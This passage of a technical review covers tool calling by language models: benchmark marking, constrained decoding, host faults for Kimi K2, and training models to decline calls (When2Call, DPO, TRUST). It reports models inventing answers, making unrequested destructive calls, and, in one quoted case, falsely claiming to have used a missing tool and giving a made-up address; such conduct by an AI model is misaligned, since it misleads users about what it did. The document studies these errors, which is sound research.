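| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

An open model with 8 billion parameters beats Sonnet 5.5 under the official marking, but Sonnet comes first under the stricter marking because it made far fewer unrequested destructive calls. Neither is the best available model. The researchers had $100 to spend on commercial models, and estimated that one run would cost $87 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $193 with Claude Fable 5.1.

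Agarwal and colleagues tested OpenAI models with their own checker. GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-5.4 each got 96% of 100 non-live requests right, but only 79.1% and 77.7% of 139 live ones. On 150 multi-turn records, they scored 62.0% and 77.3%. These multi-turn scores are not comparable with the Prague results because Agarwal and colleagues marked each turn separately. Each turn started from a correct history, so an early mistake could not affect later turns.

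Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ran these tests. When a developer reports its own score, as Cohere did, readers need to know the version, the categories and the settings. According to the software's documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the summary scores count any category left out of a run as zero. Another option marks only the items that a developer chose to run, but the result may not match the official leaderboard. Chance also affects the verdicts. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran the same open model twice under conditions that made no measurable difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed.

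### Disputed verdicts and unanswered questions

Even the official software's verdicts are open to dispute. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 200 BFCL tasks that MiniMax-M2.7 had attempted. The experts disagreed with 40 of the verdicts. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, the software marked 25 as failures, 20 of them because the final state did not match the reference. Some of these were real failures, in which the model had left out a necessary action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in details unrelated to the request.

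The 20% disagreement rate suggests that a gap of a few points between two models may be an effect of the marking. It does not mean that scores are 20 points too low, since the audit's researchers did not report how many of the 40 verdicts were too harsh and how many too lenient. They also audited only one model and were introducing a benchmark of their own.

The multi-turn tasks also penalise caution. In the basic set, the reference calls for 322 of the 734 user turns delete, send, pay or do something else destructive, and none of those turns includes a confirmation step. The scripted user cannot answer questions, so a model that stops to ask "Shall I delete it?" fails the turn.

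Two of the leaderboard's creators accept a version of this argument for voice assistants, which may mishear a name or an account number. In Salesforce's post, they and their co-authors write that penalising clarification "would encourage reckless tool calls". Their audio version of the test adds a simulated user who answers questions about spellings and exact values, and the time spent on these questions does not affect the score. In the text version, the user still does not answer questions. As for other criticisms, Gorilla invites people to report problems or submit corrections, and the release notes list fixes to questions and reference answers.

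Kovalenko and Redchych tried a similar change on the text tasks, adding a scripted user who could approve or refuse a proposed action or repeat the request. Claude Haiku 5.5's average rose by 4.4 points, but most other models gained little or nothing. The models that benefited mostly asked for clarification and hardly ever for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with the user's approval for every such call.

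## Guaranteeing the format of a call by constrained decoding

The Berkeley leaderboard detects a malformed call only after the model has written it, while constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. The method needs no extra training, and OpenAI and the main open-source programs for running models all offer it.

### Blocking illegal tokens

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the pick. For the earlier get_weather tool, whose units must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit", it works like this:

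1. The software compiles the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every acceptable call.
2. As the model writes, the software keeps track of its place in the grammar. Once the model has opened the units field, only "celsius" and "fahrenheit" are legal.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
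5. It picks a token using the new probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 2.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to "celsius", 0.3 to "C" and 0.1 to "fahrenheit", and each is a single token. "C" is illegal, so the legal probabilities sum to 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 gives new probabilities of 0.86 for "celsius" and 0.14 for "fahrenheit".

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general rule, which in simplified notation is:

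P_C(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) ÷ Z if the token is legal, and 0 if it is not

P is the model's own probability, and Z is the total probability the model gave to legal tokens at that step. The new probability of a complete legal call is its original probability divided by the product of the Zs from every step.

The simplest way to track which tokens are legal is with a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a pattern with one a, then any number of b's and c's, then one d, then any number of e's. After "ab", the legal next letters are b, c and d. The software library Outlines uses such automata. XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, which can also match brackets nested to any depth, as JSON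 sometimes requires.

The guarantee holds only if the model finishes its output. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, produced readable JSON in only 88.4% of answers even with constrained decoding, presumably because the other answers reached the length limit before the closing bracket.

Constrained decoding also slows generation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how many tokens per second two models produced with and without a JSON constraint. The constraint reduced speed by about 5% to 21%, much less than the halving Verma had predicted from older estimates.

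### A grammar with no way to decline

A grammar can force the model to do something it did not favour. Suppose a user writes "hello", and the model gives 0.7 to replying in plain text, 0.2 to calling a search tool and 0.1 to calling a weather tool. If the grammar requires a call to one of the two tools, plain text drops to zero and the software divides the other two probabilities by 0.3:

| Option | Model's own probability | Grammar requires a call | Grammar also allows plain text |
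|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Search | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Weather | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

With the stricter grammar, a greeting always leads to a tool call, and two times out of three that call is a search. Because the call is valid, the harness cannot detect from it that the model had assigned a 70% probability to making no call.

Instead of allowing plain text, a developer can add a direct-answer tool to the grammar, like Cohere's directly_answer. This works only if the model gives that tool a high probability. Blocking plain text divides its probability, say 0.7, among all the legal options in proportion to what they already had, rather than giving it all to the new tool.

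Suppose a model with little training on the direct-answer tool assigns probability 0.6 to plain text, 0.1 to the direct-answer tool, 0.2 to search and 0.1 to weather. After the decoder masks plain text, the probabilities become 0.25 for the direct-answer tool, 0.5 for search and 0.25 for weather, so the model makes an unnecessary call three times out of four. If training has instead moved the 0.6 from plain text to the direct-answer tool, that tool already has probability 0.7. Masking then changes nothing, and the model makes an unnecessary call three times in ten.

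A similar problem can occur inside a call. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris, France, but the schema accepts only "Paris, Texas" and "Lyon, France". The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to starting with "Paris" and 0.1 to starting with "Lyon", and the schema allows both. After "Paris", the schema allows only ", Texas", so constrained decoding raises the probability of that continuation to 1, even if the model had given it 0.01. The harness then looks up the weather inParis, Texas, 90% of the time.

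*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes such masking as myopic because it doesn't account for where each legal token leads. The alternative is to weight complete outputs by their probability. "Paris, Texas" would then have a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 against 0.1 for "Lyon, France", or about 8% against 92%. Exact calculation is intractable for real outputs, so practical methods approximate it. Both cities are wrong in this example, so the model also needs a legal way to report that the tool does not cover Paris, France.

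### The dispute over reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that strict formats made models worse at reasoning. They compared free text with three ways to get structured output: a JSON mode that enforced the syntax, an instruction to use a format, and a two-step method in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer. JSON mode usually did worst on reasoning tasks, but it often matched or beat the other methods on classification.

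The order of the fields explains one of the largest losses. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode response, so it gave its answer before working it out. GPT-4o-mini, using a newer service that enforced a full schema, scored 86.1% on this task, compared with 83.1% in free text. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, it scored 91.7% with the schema and 94.6% without.

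Later studies tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested six open models on maths, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the masking accounted for only 1.6 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

Verma found the reverse on GSM8K. Asking for JSON raised the scores of two of three models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. On Lee and colleagues' harder maths problems, Qwen3-8B, the only model in both studies, lost 9.1 points when asked for JSON and 15.6 when the software also enforced it. The loss therefore depends on the task and the set-up as well as the model, and neither average is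 a safe guide to a new system.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard maths problems and a function for submitting its answers. The model got 10% right when it was forced to call the function and 57% right when the call was optional, though in the optional condition it called the function only 8 times. When forced, it typically wrote the arguments without any working first, so most of the loss probably comes from the missing reasoning rather than the syntax of the call. Letting the model reason before the constraint takes effect avoids this problem.

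Fan also found that a long schema with many fields cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because the model ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues used shorter schemas and a broader mix of maths problems, and found no loss of accuracy in the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was as accurate with Fan's schema as with free text.

### A tax on small models, and a proof that masking is harmless

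Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other directly. Ray, in *The Constraint Tax*, published in May, examined models with up to 3 billion parameters, of the kind that developers run on a user's own device. In the test closest to real tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to book 200 meetings by writing a call with the date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Ray compared asking for the call in JSON with enforcing the same structure through constrained decoding:

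| Method | Valid calls | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 100% | 91.5% |
| JSON enforced by the decoder | 100% | 48.0% |

All 104 failures under the constraint had the wrong duration. In one, the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, which a real calendar would have accepted. However, constraints made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate on Ray's broader set of tasks, because it often wrote broken JSON when asked for JSON without constraints.

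In October, Nguyen and colleagues published a proof that, under certain conditions, masking cannot make a correct answer less likely. If the correct answer is legal, its new probability is the old one divided by the product of the Zs. Each Z is a sum of probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the division cannot lower the answer's probability. In the earlier example, if the user had wanted a search, masking would have raised the probability of the correct action from 0.2 to 0.67.

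The proof assumes the same prompt, the same reasoning before the answer, and a grammar that allows the correct answer. The last assumption fails when a user sends a greeting and the grammar requires a call, because the grammar rules out the correct response. The proof also does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which Nguyen and colleagues say can help or harm.

They tested the claim on maths and letter-joining tasks with open models, using the same prompt with and without constraints. The constrained versions generally did better, though strict marking accounts for some of the gains. An answer counted as wrong if the model put correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which is common and easy for a harness to handle. This probably helps explain why Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K without constraints and 86.7% with them.

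When a model already followed the format, enforcing it made almost no difference. Llama 3 8B, allowed to reason freely before answering, scored 53.6% on the letter-joining task both with and without a format constraint. Adding a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. The rule corrected slips such as "aaday" for "aady", which the model made after listing the right letters. A tool schema can include similar knowledge of the task, such as by limiting a currency field to three capital letters.

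The proof and Ray's calendar result are compatible. All of Qwen2.5-1.5B's calls were already valid without the constraint. If the grammar had accepted everything the validator accepted, and the prompt and software had been the same, the mask would have had almost nothing to block and the calls should have come out nearly unchanged. The drop of 43.5 points therefore implies that at least one of these conditions did not hold.

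One possible cause is the layout. Software for constrained decoding can fix the order of the fields or the spacing between them, both of which a schema validator ignores. The model may then have to write in a layout it would not have chosen, which changes the text it bases each later token on. Ray did not isolate the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy under constraints varied between two programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang.

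Nguyen and colleagues show that masking is not harmful in itself, but Ray shows that a working system can lose accuracy when developers turn masking on. Nguyen and colleagues did not test tool calls, and Ray tested only small models. A developer can find out whether masking harms a particular system by running the same requests with and without it and checking the contents of the calls.

### Valid calls and correct calls

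Verma made this comparison on simple requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, using its syntax-tree matching to decide whether a call was correct:

| Model | Valid without schema | Valid with schema | Correct without schema | Correct with schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

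Enforcing the schema did not improve correctness for Llama and Mistral, whose calls were already valid. For Qwen3-8B, it raised validity by 15.5 points but correctness by only 5.5. If it left the already valid calls unchanged, about 35% of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 62% of the calls that were valid without it. The requests that led the model to write broken JSON were probably harder in other ways too.

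The samples were small, with 40 items per category in each of five runs, and Verma did not record which items were in them. The gap between the two measures matters more than the exact percentages. A developer who monitored only validity would see a perfect score for all three models, although each got more than 40% of its calls wrong.

Verma also measured how often the models made no call when none of the tools fitted the request. Qwen3-8B did so 91.5% of the time, Llama 79.0% and Mistral 46.0%. A grammar that required a call would reduce all three figures to zero.

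Constraints can improve correctness a great deal when a model often breaks the format. Dang and Ermon worked with diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of one token after another. Masking each position separately fails for these models, because choices that are valid on their own can be invalid together. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that takes the first character of ".1" and the second of "1." writes "..". Their method takes the whole sequence into account. On the Berkeley leaderboard's live requests, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model chose its most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled tokens.

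### Naming the function first

A grammar that lists the available tools prevents tool hallucination, but the model can still choose the wrong one. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, examined whether reasoning first helps with that choice. The test used 200 Berkeley requests that each came with two to four functions. Qi let Qwen2.5-1.5B reason for up to a set number of tokens, cut it off, and then asked for the call:

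| Reasoning limit | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| 32 tokens | 64.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 32.0% |
| 256 tokens | 25.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 27.5% |

The remaining outputs contained no readable call. With about a sentence of reasoning, the model almost never chose the wrong function from the list, because it tended to identify the right one early. Longer reasoning led it away from the right function. For one weather request, it chose correctly after 32 tokens of reasoning, but after 256 it called a non-existent function named photosynthesis.process.

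Qi then tried a template that made the model name a function and then list the main arguments, in no more than 30 tokens. The rate of invented functions fell to 0%, but accuracy was 64.0%, the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. A limit of 16 tokens did better, at 71.5%.

On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the template reached 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for a version that allowed 32 tokens of reasoning and then forced a choice among the valid function names. Qi concludes that structured reasoning helps more than constraining the output. However, free reasoning with the same token limit and no constraint reached 82.5%. Blocking invented names cannot by itself make a correct call wrong, so the lower score probably comes from how the constrained version chose among the valid names.

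The best limit probably also differs between models. The Qwen2.5 models kept writing until Qi's software cut them off. Phi-3-mini often stopped by itself, and its score with long reasoning never fell below its score with no reasoning. None of these models was trained as extensively in long reasoning as later models were.

### The same weights on different hosts

The software around a model can also break its calls. Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models and publishes their weights, so other companies can host them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 on about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the same model running on vLLM at first produced 218.

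The investigation found three faults, all outside the weights:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn. The prompt ended after the user's message, so the model often continued the text and did not reply or call a tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's template printed the list's code in the prompt.
- Kimi K2 sometimes labelled a call "search:2" when the expected form was "functions.search:2". vLLM's parser failed on the label and discarded the whole call.

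The first two faults corrupted the model's input, and the third discarded calls the model had already written. Constrained decoding could have enforced the right label but could not have restored a missing part of the prompt.

After the fixes, the model made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Many of the invalid calls were to tools absent from the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

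In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI reports that differences between its service and other hosts are widespread. It traced a significant share of complaints about low benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. In response, Moonshot fixed the values of these settings in its own service and published tests for other hosts.

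The tool-calling test described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends each host the same prompts and compares the responses with Moonshot's own. It measures the share of calls that satisfy the schema. It also uses an F1 score to measure how closely the host matches Moonshot's service in when it calls a tool, counting both missed and extra calls.

In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, several outside hosts of the same Kimi K2 model returned 100% valid calls, while SiliconFlow returned 99.77% and Chutes 96.70%. At Chutes, 42 of 1,271 calls broke the schema. At that 3.3% error rate, a task that needs 20 calls would have at least one broken call about half the time, if errors were independent.

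A host can score 100% on this measure and still send wrong arguments. The F1 score is also coarse, because the model's decisions vary from run to run even on the same service. Moonshot accepts any F1 score above 73% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it replies. The test can therefore expose a badly broken host but may miss one that makes slightly worse decisions about when to call a tool.

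## Training models not to call, in the When2Call experiments

A grammar can allow a model to decline a tool call, but the model still has to judge when to decline. According to Ross and colleagues, most public training data in early 2025 contained many examples of models calling an available tool and far fewer of models declining to call one. When2Call tested how existing models made this choice, then trained new models to make it better.

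### Building the questions

When2Call offers a model the four responses described earlier: calling a tool, answering directly, asking the user for a missing detail, or saying that it cannot help. Ross and colleagues started with live requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. They had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, discard those that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could answer without a tool, then turn each remaining request into as many as three questions. For the earlier get_weather tool, the three could be:

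| Version | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | What's the weather in Paris, in celsius? | Call get_weather |
| Required detail removed | What's the weather, in celsius? | Ask which city |
| Related request that the tool can't meet | What's the pollen count in Paris? | Say that it cannot help |

Mixtral removed a detail from a question only if the tool had at least two required parameters, so that the question still had some content. For the last type, it wrote a request in the same subject area as the tool, to make the mismatch harder to notice. For example, the user might want grades when the model has access to a database of student records.

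The test has 3,652 questions. The correct response is a tool call for 1,295 of them, a question to the user for 1,062 and an admission of inability for 1,295. A direct answer is never correct, because every question needs live information, a database or some other tool. A model that gives a temperature for Paris without using a tool, for example, has made it up. When2Call therefore measures whether a model asks or declines when it should, but can't show whether it recognizes questions it could answer from its own knowledge.

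Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were of good quality. Small differences between high scores may therefore reflect faults in the test.

### Scoring answers that the model does not write

In the main version of the test, the software gives the model the tools and the question, then calculates the probability the model assigns to each of four prepared answers. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice, and the model writes nothing itself.

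The calculation adds up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens. Longer answers tend to have lower totals, so the software divides each total by the answer's length in bytes. For example, if a call of 90 bytes has a total of −27 and a refusal of 60 bytes has a total of −24, the refusal has the higher total, but the call has the higher score per byte (−0.30 against −0.40).

This method uses few resources and is repeatable, but a model may favour the right kind of response and still assign a low probability to the prepared wording. The method also requires access to token probabilities, so Ross and colleagues instead had closed models write their own replies to 300 of the questions, and used GPT-4 Turbo to sort the replies into the four types.

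A model that always chose the tool call would get 35.5% of the full test right. Most existing models did only moderately better, and size made little difference. Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 48.9%, 50.9% and 49.2%. GPT-4o scored 61.3% on the 300 questions.

Ross and colleagues also measured tool hallucination, using the 258 questions whose prompts listed no tools. Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call for 67% of them. The Qwen models' main fault was instead that they often avoided a call correctly but then chose a made-up answer or a needless question instead of a statement that they could not help.

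### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Ross and colleagues then trained two base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways:

- The baseline received supervised fine-tuning on existing tool-calling data.
- The supervised version also learned from new When2Call examples, each with the correct response as its target. Two examples that involved calling for every one that involved asking or declining gave the best overall results.
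- The preference version received the baseline training, followed by preference tuning on pairs of responses.

Half of the preference data trained the model to choose among the four responses by pairing the correct one with a wrong one. The other half protected its ability to make calls by pairing a correct call with a copy that lacked a required parameter, had a wrong value or left out one of several calls.

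The table gives the results, with two measures from the Berkeley leaderboard in the last two columns:

| Model and training | Tool hallucination | No call when no tool fits | Ordinary calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, baseline | 19% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, supervised | 7.0% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, preference | 1.2% | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| 4B, baseline | 16% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, supervised | 4.3% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
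| 4B, preference | 1.9% | 77.4% | 54.0% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, supervised training reduced unwanted calls but also made the model worse at ordinary ones. Preference tuning reduced unwanted calls further and left ordinary calls as accurate as at baseline. The smaller model's accuracy on ordinary calls was 3.9 points below baseline after preference tuning, a smaller drop than after supervised training.

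The hallucination rates for the larger model correspond to about 49, 18 and 3 of the 258 questions. The Berkeley results are better evidence of a general improvement than the When2Call results, because Ross and colleagues made the When2Call training set with the same procedure as the test, though from different source requests.

The scoring method probably understates the benefit of preference tuning. The larger model's F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken choices of each type of response, was 49.4 after supervised training and 52.4 after preference tuning. When the models wrote their own replies and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, the scores were 57.1 and 66.1.

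### Why a wrong answer helps

A supervised example shows a model what to do in one situation. A model trained on many examples of asking the user a question may learn to ask more often in general, without learning which requests need a question. A preference pair also shows the model a wrong response. For example, the preferred response can be to ask for the city, and the rejected one to invent it. In another pair, the preferred response can be to call get_weather, and the rejected one to ask for a city that the user has already named.

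Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, makes this comparison explicit. In the notation used earlier for Cohere's method, with *y⁺* as the better output and *y⁻* as the worse one, it calculates:

margin = ln(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x))

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. At the start, the model matches the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training can reduce the loss by making the better output more probable or the worse one less probable. The loss in supervised fine-tuning has no term for the worse output.

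Ross and colleagues did not isolate this effect, because their preference version also had a different mixture of data and an extra stage of training. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, ran a closer comparison. They took a Llama 3 8B model that already had supervised training in tool use and gave it more training on whole conversations. One version saw only the good conversations, and others saw the same conversations paired with bad ones:

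| Further training | Calls correct | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 63.9% | 82.6% |
| Good conversations only | 45.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Pairs, basic loss | 85.7% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| Pairs, adjusted loss | 85.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% |

Training on the good conversations alone taught the model to ask and decline, but nearly halved its accuracy on calls, even though the good conversation was an immediate call in almost half of the pairs. Training on the pairs prevented this loss. The adjusted version also corrected for length, since conversations with a question are longer. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment once, on a Korean test, so the large drop in call accuracy is more informative than the small differences between the two paired versions.

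Training on pairs still requires a balanced mixture. The data of Jung and colleagues contained about one-seventh as many pairs for unsuitable tools as for complete requests. When they trained another 8-billion-parameter model on it, the model's score for declining fell from 91.3% to 82.6%. The opposite imbalance also causes problems. When Ross and colleagues added examples that matched tools at random with unrelated questions, their 4-billion-parameter model stopped making some of the calls it should have made.

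Developers still use such pairs. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose preference data consist of 1,150 pairs, each with two different decisions at the same point in a task. The developers continued the task from each decision and used the outcomes to judge which was better.

### A remaining bias towards calling

Newer small models still call tools too readily. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran When2Call on six models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. The models' overall accuracy was between 55% and 70%, and they did far better on questions that required a call than on the others. For example, when a Spotify request didn't include a song name or device, one model called the tool instead of asking for them.

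Shi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They identified patterns of internal activity that accompanied calls and others that accompanied questions to the user, then fitted this rule:

probability of a call = σ(β × (call activity − no-call activity) + β₀)

In all six models β₀ was positive, so a call was more likely than not even when the two kinds of activity were equal. If only the balance of activity mattered, β₀ would be zero and equal activity would give a 50% chance of a call.

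The position of "equal" depends on which patterns the researchers select and how they average them, so the fitted rule is weak evidence by itself. They also altered the models' internal activity to cancel the bias. Accuracy on questions that needed no call rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, with little loss on the other questions. But overall accuracy rose by at most 5 points, so the bias accounts for only part of the errors.

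### TRUST and confident mistakes

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to choose whether to call a tool, but it may make the model's mistakes harder to detect. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it replies. The study measured the model's confidence by perplexity, which is 1 if the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 1, and 2 if it gave each token a probability of one half.

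Before training, correct decisions usually had lower perplexity than wrong ones. After ordinary GRPO on the When2Call training set, wrong decisions often had low perplexity too. The overlap between the perplexity distributions of correct and wrong decisions, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, so confidence had become a poorer guide to correctness. Zhou and colleagues' introduction describes these figures as the share of decisions that were wrong but confident, which their formula does not measure.

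Their remedy, TRUST, adds the gap in perplexity to the reward:

reward = format score + answer score + c × decision score

c = σ((mean perplexity of wrong decisions − mean perplexity of right decisions) ÷ 0.1)

The decision score is 3 for the right choice, 2 if the model confuses a call with a direct answer or asking with declining, and 1 for any other mistake. Suppose wrong decisions have a mean perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.2. Then c is 0.73, so the reward is 3 × 0.73 = 2.19 for a right decision and 1 × 0.73 = 0.73 for a mistake that scores 1. If the perplexities are swapped, c is 0.27 and the rewards are 0.81 and 0.27.

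The intention is to push the perplexities of right and wrong decisions apart. After training with TRUST, the overlap was 35.3%, close to its original level. The results on other measures were:

| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | When2Call accuracy | Tool hallucination | False direct answers | Berkeley multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 22.8% |
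| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% | 49.6% |

Ordinary GRPO was better than TRUST at preventing calls to tools that did not exist, but the model it trained made up more answers. Many developers would prefer TRUST's errors, because a harness can reject a call to an unknown tool, whereas a made-up answer, such as a false temperature, reaches the user as an ordinary reply. Questions without tools also make up only 7% of When2Call, so tool hallucination has little effect on overall accuracy.

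The difference was larger in multi-turn tasks, where ordinary GRPO more than halved the model's score. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use in conversation, ordinary GRPO lowered the overall score from 52.9 to 39.4, although it gave the best result on requests with missing information. The model had become too cautious. TRUST raised the overall score to 56.4.

It is less clear why TRUST works. The factor c is the same for every output in a GRPO group, so if the outputs differ only in their decisions, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels c. For example, if two right decisions each get a reward of 2.19 and two wrong ones get 0.73, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages are the same if the rewards are 0.81 and 0.27. As the formulas stand, c matters only because it changes how much the decision counts relative to the format and the answer. Yet the ordinary GRPO run,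 which used the same reward with c fixed at 1, had very different results.

Zhou and colleagues also report that TRUST matched Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 80.5%. Their scores for untrained models warrant some caution, because MiniMax-M2.5 scored 23.9%, less than a model would score by always calling a tool.

A further experiment added the TRUST reward to training on whole conversations. A labelling model marked at most two important decisions in each conversation, and the usual reward for completing the task covered the rest. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62.3% on When2Call, compared with 43.8% without the extra reward, and also did better on the Berkeley leaderboard and ToolSandbox. It still called non-existent tools on about half of the questions that came with no tools.

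### Reasoning and tool hallucination

Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a tool hallucination rate of 41.5% before Zhou and colleagues trained it. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training models to reason causes such errors. They wrote requests for 296 tools and tested each under two conditions. In one, the user named a tool but the prompt provided no tools. In the other, the prompt provided only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

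Qwen2.5-7B was asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool it did not have. Its response included a false claim that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Yin and colleagues count both this kind of response and any direct answer to the question as tool hallucination. When2Call treats a direct answer as a separate error, so the hallucination rates from the two tests are not comparable.

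Versions of a model that reasoned had higher rates than versions that did not:

| Model | No tool: without reasoning | No tool: with reasoning | Irrelevant tool: without reasoning | Irrelevant tool: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek (671B) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

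The Qwen3-8B comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it tests the same model with reasoning mode off and on. The models in the other comparisons also differ in training. Kimi K2's low rates show that reasoning does not always make a model hallucinate often.

Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on synthetic tasks that required tools. In the condition without tools, hallucination rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when the model had to reason before acting. When it learned to call tools without reasoning, under the same reward, the rate rose only to 41.4%. They conclude that the reasoning step matters more than reinforcement learning itself. But the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 compared with 0.28, so part of the gap may reflect how much training changed each model.

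Training on school-level maths problems, with no tools involved, also increased hallucination. The model's internal activity changed too, but these changes do not explain the increase. After the maths training, activity had changed much more for tool requests than for maths problems, which might suggest damage to whatever the model used to judge tools. But training on tool tasks changed activity for both kinds of input by similar amounts.

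Two remedies had limited success. Telling the model to use only the tools provided in the prompt lowered the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO, with pairs that favoured honesty when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available, lowered it to 55.8% but also cut the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but the results of Ross and colleagues suggest otherwise. Their preference tuning left the 8-billion-parameter model's ordinary calls intact, though that model had not gone through reasoning training.

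### Rewarding a model for declining

A similar problem appears outside tool use. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, reports that reasoning training made models worse at declining to answer, and that letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy without improving its ability to abstain.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that the training reward encourages models to guess. In ordinary maths training, a correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess can therefore only help, and the habit of guessing carries over to requests that need a missing tool. If a wrong answer lost a point instead, a model would gain on average from answering only when its chance of being right exceeded 50%.

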